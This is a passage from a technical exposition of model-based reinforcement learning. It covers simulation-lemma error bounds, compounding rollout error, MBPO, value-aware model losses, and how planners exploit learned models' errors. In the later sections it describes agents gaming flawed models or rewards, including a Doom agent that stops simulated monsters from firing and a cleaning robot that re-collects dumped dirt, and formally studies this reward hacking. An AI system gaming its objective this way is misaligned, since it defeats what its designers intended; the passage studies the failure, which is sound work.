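where $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ are the true and predicted returns from the starting state, and $d^\pi$ is the policy's visitation distribution in the real environment. This is an exact equality.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it works and never breaks down, but the model gives it a 0.5% chance per step of breaking down permanently. At $\gamma=0.9$, its true return is 10 and its predicted return is 9.57. The one-step error $g$ is $-0.005\times9.57$, or about −0.048, and multiplying it by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=9$ gives the −0.43 difference between the predicted and true returns.

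The more familiar form of the lemma is a bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $g$ is at most the summed absolute difference between the two distributions times $1/(1-\gamma)$. Jiang also drops the factor $\gamma$, which leaves

$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

In the robot example, the model moves 0.005 of probability from one outcome to another, so the summed difference is 0.01. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound on the error in predicted return is 1, and the largest possible error is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound and the largest possible error are both 100, so the bound gives no information about the error.

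A small change to the proof halves the bound. Both distributions sum to one, so subtracting the same constant from every value leaves $g$ unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of their range halves the largest possible absolute value, so $g$ is at most the total variation distance times $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the best possible version. They point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions instead. If the summed difference is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, at least a fraction $1-\epsilon/2$ of the overlap survives each step, and with known rewards this gives

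$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

The robot that never breaks down meets this bound exactly.

| Bound for a summed difference of 0.01 | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible return | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Jiang's form | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| With the midpoint subtracted | 0.45 | 49.5 | 4,995 |
| Lobel and Parr | 0.43 | 33 | 833 |

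The tight version of the bound never exceeds the largest possible return, but at $\gamma=0.99$ it still allows an error of a third of that return. When a planner picks the policy with the highest predicted return, that policy's true return can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the bound, since the model may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the chosen one's.

These worst-case bounds are very loose for realistic models. At $\gamma=0.9$, an average total variation distance of 0.1 (the upper bound for a KL divergence of 0.02 nats) permits an error of 9 in a return whose maximum is 10, even for a policy that visits exactly the states in the data. For any other policy, the coverage ratio weakens the guarantee further.

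### Errors that cancel and errors that count

The equality is more informative than the bounds because it multiplies each error in probability by the value of the corresponding next state. Suppose a robot's next step takes it to loading bay A, to loading bay B or down a staircase, and the fitted values of these states are 8, 8 and 0. Here are the true probabilities and two candidate models.

| | Bay A | Bay B | Stairs | Total variation | KL (nats) | Error in expected value |
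|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | | | |
| Model 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.014 | +0.072 |

Model 1 assigns the wrong probabilities to the two bays, but the bays are equally valuable, so these errors cancel in the predicted return. Model 2 has a far higher likelihood but underestimates the chance of falling by a factor of ten. If the robot faced this choice at every step, with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, Model 2 would overestimate the robot's return by about 0.65.

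Model 2 has the higher likelihood, but a designer who cares only about this task would choose Model 1. The two criteria can conflict when the model must have some error. With enough data and a flexible enough model class, they agree, because the true model has no error of either kind.

### Compounding error

In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. If a robot's predicted position is off by a centimetre after one step, the second prediction starts from the wrong place and adds its own error. Practitioners call this compounding error.

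*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) includes a short proof of how fast it can grow. Suppose one step of the learned model stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L$, and its one-step error is at most $\epsilon$. The error $e_k$ after $k$ steps then satisfies $e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\epsilon$, so

$$e_K\le\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{K-1}).$$

| Stretching factor $L$ | Limit after 20 steps, for a 1 cm one-step error |
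|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 cm |
| 1.0 | 20 cm |
| 1.1 | 57 cm |
| 1.5 | 66 m |

A designer can therefore reduce rollout error by making each prediction more accurate or by reducing how much the model stretches earlier errors. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*. Their model, SALT, multiplies the latent state by a matrix that depends only on the action and then adds a vector, so an early error grows or shrinks in the same way whatever the state. They also trained it on five-step rollouts of its own predictions. SALT's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times that of LeWorldModel, a latent world model trained on single steps. But averaged over four simulated tasks, a planner succeeded in 92.7% of episodes with SALT and 82.7% with LeWorldModel. Most of the gain came from a task with a robot arm and a cube, where success rose from 67.3% to 94.0%. On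 Push-T the difference was less than a percentage point. The comparison used one trained model of each kind per task.

Another way to limit the error is to take fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a model that needs up to 16 recursive predictions to look two seconds ahead with one that needs a single prediction. The recursive model is more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the single-prediction model is more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with one-step models got worse as the simulated horizon grew from one step to five. Replacing those models with a diffusion model that predicts several steps together improved performance by 44%. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reviews such remedies and concludes that none eliminates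 the problem.

### Short rollouts from real states

The best-known remedy is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which fits an ensemble of Gaussian networks by maximum likelihood. MBPO starts each rollout from a state chosen at random from real experience, follows the current policy in the model for $k$ steps, and trains soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm, on the simulated transitions. Because MBPO uses many short rollouts instead of a few long ones, the model never has to predict a thousand steps ahead, even if the task lasts that long.

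Janner and colleagues derived a bound to guide the choice of $k$. With rewards of at most 1, and after combining two of its terms, it is

$$J(\pi)\ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi)-2\Big[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\Big].$$

Here $J_{\text{branch}}$ is the return under the branched scheme, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's total variation error under the new policy. The first term shrinks with $k$ because the rollouts start in states that the old policy visited, and longer rollouts give the new policy time to reach the states it would visit itself. The second grows with $k$ as model errors accumulate. Adding a step to a rollout of length $k$ improves the bound if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_m$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi=0.10$ and $\epsilon_m=0.09$, the best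 length is 11 steps.

$\epsilon_m$ is unknown for a policy that has not yet run. In the worst case, it is the error on the old policy's data plus $2\epsilon_\pi$. This sum always exceeds $\epsilon_\pi$, so the best rollout length under the bound is zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured the error on new policies and found that it rose more slowly with policy change when the model had more training data. The case for model rollouts rests on this measurement rather than on the worst-case theory.

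On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were usable but worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. Over a 450-step sequence of actions replayed in the model, the predicted hopping motion gradually lost its shape. A trained policy's predicted and real returns were still highly correlated, which can happen when errors in the state have little effect on value.

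Later tests showed that short rollouts alone do not make MBPO reliable. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran MBPO on fifteen DeepMind Control Suite tasks with the settings that had worked on the OpenAI Gym tasks. On several of the fifteen, the policy never improved, although both suites use the same physics engine. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) looked for the cause using one-step rollouts, which ruled out compounding error, and found two faults in the fitted model.

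- A single network predicted both the change in state and the reward. The two were on very different scales, which suppressed learning of the reward. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, predicted rewards clustered near zero.
- Predicting the change in state instead of the next state itself inflated the model's variance on the failing tasks.

Putting the model's outputs on a common scale and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed. In an ablation on the humanoid task, neither change was enough alone. Two variants of MBPO that use the model's uncertainty to filter or penalize simulated data had the same failures until the underlying model was fixed.

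### Jiang's puzzle

The simulation lemma shows that the error in a likelihood-trained model's predicted return, as a share of the largest possible return, grows in proportion to the effective horizon. Jiang notes that this is generally the best that any method learning from single transitions can achieve. Popular model-free methods often do worse when choosing a policy, with errors that grow with the square of the horizon. Yet practitioners associate severe compounding of errors with model-based methods in particular.

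Jiang's proposed answer is that the one-step error in practice differs from the one in the lemma. The lemma requires a small total variation distance, but many deep learning systems fit a deterministic prediction by squared error, which does not ensure that this distance is small. The lemma then places no useful limit on how the errors accumulate.

Deterministic models do sometimes work, and the equality helps to explain when. If the true next state is $f(s,a)$ and the model predicts $\hat f(s,a)$, then $g(s,a)$ is just $\hat V^\pi(\hat f(s,a))-\hat V^\pi(f(s,a))$. If the fitted value function changes by at most $c$ per metre, this difference is at most $c$ times the distance between the two states, and

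$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,c}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\big\|.$$

Suppose a robot crosses an open floor where value changes by 0.1 per metre, and the model's predicted position is off by a centimetre at each step. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the maximum return is 100, the error in the predicted return is at most 0.1, even though every prediction is at total variation distance 1 from the true next-state distribution. At the top of a staircase, two positions a centimetre apart can have values of 60 and 0, so the same prediction error can matter much more.

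The smoothness of the fitted value function is a property of the learned model, so the designer can in principle check it. Differences between states can compound over repeated steps in the model, making the value less smooth. If the reward changes by at most $r$ per metre, and one step in the model under a deterministic policy stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$, then the fitted value changes by at most $r/(1-\gamma L)$ per metre, provided that $\gamma L$ is below 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is $10r$ for $L=1$ and $100r$ for $L=1.1$, but the formula gives no bound for $L=1.2$. Linear control is a favourable case because its value functions are quadratic and therefore smooth over any bounded range of states.

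Jiang offers this as one possible explanation, and it is probably incomplete. MBPO's networks were probabilistic and trained by maximum likelihood, yet their long rollouts still deteriorated. In a nearly deterministic simulator, a fitted Gaussian can be very narrow, so even a small error in its mean can produce a large total variation distance. Two Gaussians of equal width whose means differ by four standard deviations have a total variation distance of 0.95. Although maximum likelihood is the right objective in this case, the fitted model can still fall far short of the accuracy the theorem requires.

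### Does higher likelihood mean better control?

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption behind the two-step recipe. They collected 1,000 models of cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. For each model, they recorded both the average reward a planner earned with it over ten trials and its log-likelihood on three datasets. One contained expert behaviour, another came from the learning agent, and the third was spread across the whole state space.

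Models with higher likelihood on expert data tended to yield more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole state space. One would expect this from the simulation lemma, which weights errors by how often a good policy visits each state and so gives almost no weight to most of the state space. Part of the mismatch between likelihood and reward therefore comes from the data the designer uses to measure likelihood.

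In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues held the data fixed and started with a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, compared with about 180 for a solved task. They adjusted the model's last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on the agent's own data improved slightly. This proves that likelihood does not determine control performance, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because they found this one by deliberate search.

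The researchers also tried giving less weight to training examples far from an expert's trajectory. This helped when the dataset was small, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Focusing the training too narrowly on that trajectory hurt performance, because the planner's actions strayed from it into states the model had not learned to predict.

A survey of 46 papers on the problem by Wei and colleagues describes several later methods that avoid the need for an expert by weighting data according to the current policy. A 2023 study found that models fitted to all past data were less accurate on the most recent data, which matter most for the next policy update. Another method from that year, Transition Occupancy Matching, gives more weight to transitions that resemble the current policy's and learned faster than MBPO on simulated robots. Both methods still maximize a weighted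 likelihood. The survey also cites evidence that performance improves less and less as models become more accurate.

One-step error is also only weakly linked to planning success in world models from 2026, though the cause can lie outside the model. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel on a task where a dot must pass through a door between two rooms. The largest one-step error was seven times the smallest. For nearby goals, the planner succeeded more often with more accurate models. For distant goals, it did best by a wide margin with the least accurate model, and with either of the others it ended up farther from the goal than if it had acted at random. Each version came from a single training run, so the ordering could be partly luck.

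*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a follow-up, found little of the compounding that had seemed the obvious explanation. After 15 recursive predictions, covering 75 environment steps, the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, although the goals were 100 steps away, so it never used most of the range over which the model was accurate.

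### Training a model to predict values

If only errors that change value matter, why not train on those errors alone? Value-aware losses do this. In *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), Farahmand proposed minimizing

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]\Big)^2,$$

where $V$ is the current estimate of the value function. When $V=\hat V^\pi$, this is the square of $g(s,a)$ in the simulation lemma. An earlier version guards against the worst value function in a chosen set. In the example with the loading bays, the loss is zero for the model that confuses the bays and positive for the one that underestimates falls.

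Grimm and colleagues generalized the idea in 2020 with the principle of value equivalence. Two models are equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy with a value function. Adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of models equivalent to the true one until only the true one remains. MuZero is a related method, since it trains its model to predict rewards and values several steps ahead.

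Alternatives to maximum likelihood help mainly when the model cannot represent everything. According to Wei and colleagues, a loss weighted by the gradient of the value function matched maximum likelihood on simulated robots when the network was large, and beat it when the network had fewer layers or the state included irrelevant variables. Value-equivalent models beat likelihood-trained ones on small tasks when the designers severely restricted the model's rank. A related loss based on policy gradients handled irrelevant variables better than maximum likelihood in linear control, but not on simulated robots.

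There is also a statistical trap. The loss above compares two averages, but a program has one recorded next state $s'$ and often one sampled prediction $\hat s'$. Squaring the difference between their values gives, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big(V(\hat s')-V(s')\big)^2=\big(\mathbb{E}V(\hat s')-\mathbb{E}V(s')\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,V(\hat s')+\mathrm{Var}\,V(s').$$

The last term does not depend on the model, but the middle one does, and training can reduce it by making the model less random than the environment. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that the usual sampled losses can therefore be lower for a wrong model than for the true one, even with unlimited data. The paper's correction draws several predictions from the model and subtracts an estimate of their variance from the loss. In small random environments,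 it gave the lowest value errors except where the dynamics were nearly deterministic. It clearly improved a MuZero-style loss on humanoid control tasks but made less difference on tasks with a simulated dog.

A deterministic model has no variance of its own, so it avoids the problem caused by model variance. Voelcker and colleagues also showed that, under continuity assumptions, for any given value function there is a deterministic model that predicts the expected next value correctly, even in a random environment. A different value function may require a different model.

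### How the true model can lose

Jiang gives an example of a two-step task with two actions, left and right. Whichever action the agent takes first, it lands in state A or state C with equal probability, and never in a third state, B. The second action earns a reward that depends on the state.

| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The data come from random actions. To compute a multi-step reward-prediction loss, the program starts at the first state, replays the recorded actions in the candidate model, and squares the difference between the predicted and recorded rewards.

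The true model samples A or C independently of where the agent actually went, so half the time it samples the wrong state and its predicted reward is off by 1. Its average squared loss is 1/2. A wrong model that always predicts B is off by 1/2 every time, so its loss is lower, at 1/4. Yet the best policy, which goes left in A and right in C, has a true return of 1, and the wrong model predicts 1/2.

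Subtracting the true model's variance of 1/4 only makes the two models tie. The deeper problem is that the loss replays actions regardless of the states in between, so it cannot measure the benefit of reacting to them. The wrong model is value-equivalent for the random policy, under which all three states are worth 1/2. A one-step value-aware loss would detect the error if it used the best policy's values (1 for A and C, 1/2 for B), but the agent does not have those values until it has solved the task. The log-likelihood detects the error after one recorded transition, because the wrong model gives A and C zero probability.

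Jiang's other counterexample has deterministic dynamics. The true environment is a chain in which both actions lead to the same next state, and going right at the last step earns nothing. The wrong model remembers every past action and predicts a reward of 100 only if all of them were moves to the right. The error in predicted rewards appears only in data that contain this sequence, which random actions produce about once in a million attempts at a 20-step task. The coverage ratio for individual state-action pairs is still at most 2 for every policy. This coverage is enough to detect the wrong model by its likelihood, because the first recorded move to the right contradicts its prediction of the next state. Detecting it by its reward predictions requires coverage of entire action sequences, which becomes exponentially harder as the task gets longer.

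### One model for many tasks

The log-likelihood does not depend on rewards. A model with a small total variation error predicts returns accurately for every reward function between 0 and 1 and every policy that the data cover, without retraining. Suppose loading bay A closes, so that its value drops from 8 to 0 while bay B's value stays the same. The correct expected value is now 3.92. The model that had confused the bays predicts 0.72, and the likelihood-trained model predicts 3.99.

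Wei and colleagues raise the same concern about reusing value-aware models. Many different models lead to the same best policy on one task, so success on that task does not show which one training found. A designer also cannot safely correct such a model in only a few states, because the errors removed may have been cancelling out others.

Training on many tasks reduces the problem, since each new reward function rules out some wrong models. TD-MPC2, which trains its model to predict values, rewards and its own future latent states, learned 80 control tasks at once. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning it on new tasks performed almost twice as well as training from scratch. The latent-state loss may account for some of that transfer, because it trains the model to predict what happens next whether or not it affects the current task's reward.

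## How planning exploits a model's errors

The simulation lemma bounds the gap between predicted and true returns for a fixed policy. A planner, however, picks its policy because the predicted return is high. If the model overestimates the returns of some policies and underestimates others, the policy with the highest predicted return is more likely to be an overestimated one. The result is model exploitation, in which a policy does well in the learned model because of the model's errors and does worse in the real environment.

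### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose the delivery robot has tried each of ten routes three times, and each route's true chance of arrival is 0.6. The chance that a given route has three arrivals is $0.6^3$, or 22%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is $1-0.784^{10}$, or 91%. A planner that picks the route with the highest observed frequency of arrival predicts an arrival chance of 0.97 on average, but the robot arrives only 60% of the time. The prediction is too high because the planner selects the highest of ten estimates, even though each estimate is correct on average.

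The same thing happens with any noisy estimates. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat\mu_i$ an estimate that is correct on average. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for any particular option, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat\mu_j\big]\;\ge\;\max_i\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_i]\;=\;\max_i\,\mu_i.$$

The two sides are equal only if one option has the highest estimate every time. The true value of the chosen option cannot exceed the right-hand side, so on average its estimate is too high by at least the difference between the two sides. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

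How large is the effect? Suppose $K$ options are equally good and the errors $\epsilon_j$ are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j\epsilon_j]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j e^{t\epsilon_j}\Big]\;=\;K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$ limits the average overestimate to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$.

| Options | Average overestimate, independent errors | Limit |
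|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 2.1σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 3.7σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 5.3σ |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options and shrinks as $\sigma$ does. With 30 trips on each of the ten routes, the planner's average prediction falls from 0.97 to about 0.74, and with 300 trips it falls to 0.64.

In this example the robot arrives less often than it estimated, but its choice does no harm because all ten routes are equally good. Suppose it can also take the long route, which has a true chance of 0.78 and has been tried a hundred times. The estimate for the long route stays close to 0.78, so any short route with a perfect record beats it. The planner therefore picks a worse route 91% of the time, which lowers the chance of arriving by 0.16 on average. Scarce data can make estimates much too high or much too low, but the planner acts only on the high ones.

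Planning over many steps repeats this selection in every state. Suppose each state offers ten equally good actions, and the model's errors shift each action's estimated value by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-looking action appears about 0.15 better than it is. Each state's estimated value also includes the discounted excess from later states, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the predicted return is about 15 too high. The same errors would mostly cancel for a policy fixed in advance.

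### Bias in the value of a fixed policy

Estimated transitions can bias predicted values even when nobody selects anything. Suppose a machine earns 1 for every step it runs, starting with the current one, and keeps running with probability $p=0.9$ after each step. Its value is

$$V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma p},$$

which is 6.9 at $\gamma=0.95$. An estimate of $p$ from 20 observed steps is correct on average, but the value calculated from it averages 8.7. Overestimating $p$ by 0.05 raises the value by 3.4, while underestimating it by 0.05 lowers the value by only 1.7. With 100 observed steps, the average excess shrinks from 1.8 to about 0.3.

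Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) worked out approximate formulas for this bias, and for the variance, in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*. With several states, the estimated value of a fixed policy is

$$\hat V=(I-\gamma\hat P)^{-1}R,$$

where $\hat P$ is now the matrix of estimated transition probabilities under the policy and $R$ lists the expected reward in each state. Expanding the inverse in powers of the estimation error gives a first-order term that averages to zero and a second-order term that generally doesn't. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the result for a Bayesian posterior and describes how the second-order approximation yields confidence intervals for the value. For the machine, the second-order term accounts for 1.3 of the excess of 1.8, so the approximation is rough when data are this scarce. Mannor and colleagues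 checked their formulas on the customer records of a mail-order catalogue firm.

This bias can be positive or negative. If every running step gave a reward of -1 instead of 1, the estimate would be too low by the same 1.8. By contrast, selecting the highest estimate always pushes the prediction upward.

### How the idea developed

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the use of "exploit" for planning that takes advantage of a model's errors to a 1996 paper by Jeff Schneider, which used estimates of a model's uncertainty to make learned control safer. In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues described policies exploiting regions where a learned model had little data, and they trained an ensemble of models to address this.

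In the best-known example, also from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a level from the video game Doom, where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all, but these movements had no such effect in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random made the trick harder to use. The term "model exploitation" caught on after this work and the 2019 MBPO paper by Janner and colleagues.

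### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives the idea a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the learned model. The two transition models are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi).$$

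The definition depends only on how the models rank policies. A model that underestimated every return by half would satisfy it, but a very accurate model could violate it if it reversed the order of just one pair of policies.

The main theorem shows that reversals are almost unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough. With finitely many states and actions, a pair of models is exploitable if the set contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to it. The exceptions are models in which every policy earns the same return and pairs of models that rank all policies identically.

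The proof uses small changes to a policy. For a finite problem, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations whose solution is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Both returns therefore change smoothly with the policy, and each has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. The policies reached by a small step forward and a small step backward along that change form a reversed pair. The open set can contain no reversed pairs only if the gradients point the same way throughout it, and the paper proves that the two models would then rank all policies identically.

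The theorem applies to the set of all stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities whenever they return to a state. It also applies to the set of policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting the planner to either of these smaller sets therefore does not remove every reversal.

But a reversal in how a model ranks two policies may have no practical importance. Suppose three routes have true arrival chances of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40, and a model's only error is to put the last at 0.41. One policy always takes the middle route, and another takes the best route 19% of the time and the worst route otherwise. The model ranks the second policy higher, at about 0.503 against 0.50, but its true arrival chance is 0.495, so choosing it lowers the chance of arrival by half a percentage point.

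| Policy | True chance | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best route | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Always the middle route | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 19% best, 81% worst | 0.495 | 0.503 |

The model reverses the order of the last two policies, so it is exploitable. The reversal amounts to half a percentage point, and a planner would choose neither policy, because the best route is the same in the model and in reality. Any reversal among near-optimal policies is small, because two policies within 0.01 of the best true return can differ from each other by at most 0.01.

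Many planners also search only deterministic policies, which always include a best policy when the problem is finite. The widget shop has six stock levels and three order sizes, so it has 729 deterministic policies. The theorem does not apply to them because a finite set contains no open subset. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow two models to rank policies differently without any reversal. Its counterexample is a set of three policies that does not allow this, because every possible transition model ranks them the same way.

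### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking is a similar failure in which the reward function is wrong instead of the transition model. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects might learn to tip the dirt out and collect it again. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking by the same kind of reversal, with two reward functions in place of two transition models, and proved that it is unavoidable on policy sets containing an open subset.

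Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly to transition errors, because a policy's return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, since an early transition affects every later one. The new theorem avoids this problem by treating returns as functions of the policy, whatever causes them to disagree. It therefore covers errors in both rewards and transitions, and includes the earlier result as a special case.

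The 2026 paper also shows that every case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking. For a reversed pair, the construction keeps the true transitions and gives each state-action pair a new reward equal to how much more often $\pi'$ visits it than $\pi$ does. The policy $\pi'$ has the higher return under the new reward and the lower return under the original one. But the construction doesn't use the learned model and works for any two policies with different true returns, so it does little to explain how the two failures are related in practice. The converse is false. If the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and each policy always presses one particular button, two reward functions can rank the policies differently, but under either one, every transition model gives the same ranking.

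### A safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal counts only if one policy's true return is higher by more than $\varepsilon$ while the other policy's predicted return is higher by more than $\varepsilon$. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one exceeds $\varepsilon$.

Lobel and Parr's bound limits that error. For rewards between 0 and 1, an effective horizon of $h$ steps, and a total variation distance of at most $\delta$ between the two models at every state-action pair, it is

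$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

The longest horizon that keeps $B$ within the tolerance comes from solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$. The paper calls it the safe horizon:

$$H=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}+\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2}.$$

No reversal exceeds the tolerance at any effective horizon up to $H$. With $\varepsilon=1$, $H$ is 11 steps when $\delta=0.01$ and about 33 when $\delta=0.001$.

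A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the largest possible return grows too. A tolerance of 1 is 9% of the maximum return at 11 steps and 3% at 33 steps. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the maximum return, the same bound gives a horizon of $1+1/(9\delta)$.

| Largest error $\delta$ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of maximum return |
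|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |

A model ten times as accurate thus allows a horizon about three times as long under the fixed tolerance and about ten times as long under the proportional one. Jiang and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2015 that a planner should use a shorter effective horizon when data are scarce.

The formula is exact for the worst case, in which the model swaps the effects of a good action and a bad one, and most models do better. But the formula requires a limit on the error at every state-action pair, and maximum likelihood only controls the average error over the data. If the model's prediction is completely wrong for even one untried action, $\delta$ is 1, and with a tolerance of 1 the guarantee covers two steps.

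The guarantee still allows a planner that always takes the highest predicted return to lose up to $2\varepsilon$ within the safe horizon. Suppose the effective horizon is 11 and a robot earns 1 per step until its machine breaks down. Machine A never breaks, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking at each step. Machine B has a 1.99% chance, which the model puts at 0.99%. The largest error is 0.01, so 11 steps is a safe horizon for a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$. The predicted returns are 10.00 for A and 10.01 for B, so the planner chooses B. The true returns are 11 and 9.17, so the robot loses 1.83. The definition does not count this as a reversal because the predicted returns are almost equal.

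### Repairing a model with preferences

Three of the same researchers tried to correct models directly. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, start from the observation that people can easily spot an impossible event, such as an object passing through a wall, even if they could not demonstrate the right behaviour themselves. Their method shows an annotator two imagined pieces of trajectory, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and asks which is more physically realistic. It then adjusts the transition model to make the preferred piece more likely, using

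$$\Pr(\sigma^0\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0)-\ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}},$$

where $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ is the log-likelihood of the piece under the model.

The wording of the question put to annotators matters. Suppose that in one imagined trajectory a robot passes through a wall and reaches its goal in three steps, while in another it walks around the wall and takes seven. An annotator asked which robot did the task better might choose the first, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploitation of the model's error.

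Most imagined transitions are already correct, so labeling random ones wastes labels. RENEW trains three models and requests labels mainly for states where their predictions differ. Bhamidipaty and colleagues pretrained models of small mazes on 500 recorded transitions and then gave each method 1,600 labels.

| Share of transitions correct (%) | 5×5 maze | 10×10 maze | 20×20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
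| Pretrained | 83.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Labels on random states | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| RENEW | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on random states raised the pretrained model's average error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. But on two simple control tasks with continuous states, random selection gave more accurate models than RENEW when both methods compared two candidates at a time.

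A program that knew the true transitions, rather than people, produced these labels. It could have supplied the correct next state instead, which would have been far more informative. A model trained from scratch needed about a million preferences to match the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the models' accuracy, but did not train policies in them and compare the predicted returns with real ones. The experiments therefore show that preferences can remove errors a planner might exploit, but not how much exploitation this prevents.

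### Short horizons and replanning

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for exploitation of model errors and found little. Their planner uses model-predictive control, replanning after every action. It takes five action sequences proposed by a learned policy, adjusts each with one gradient step to raise its predicted return, and picks the best. They combined it with the world model of an early Dreamer agent and planned 15 steps ahead. On Acrobot Swingup, where a motor must swing up a two-link pendulum, the predicted and actual returns were close. They suggest that the short horizon limits the errors and that replanning corrects some of the rest.

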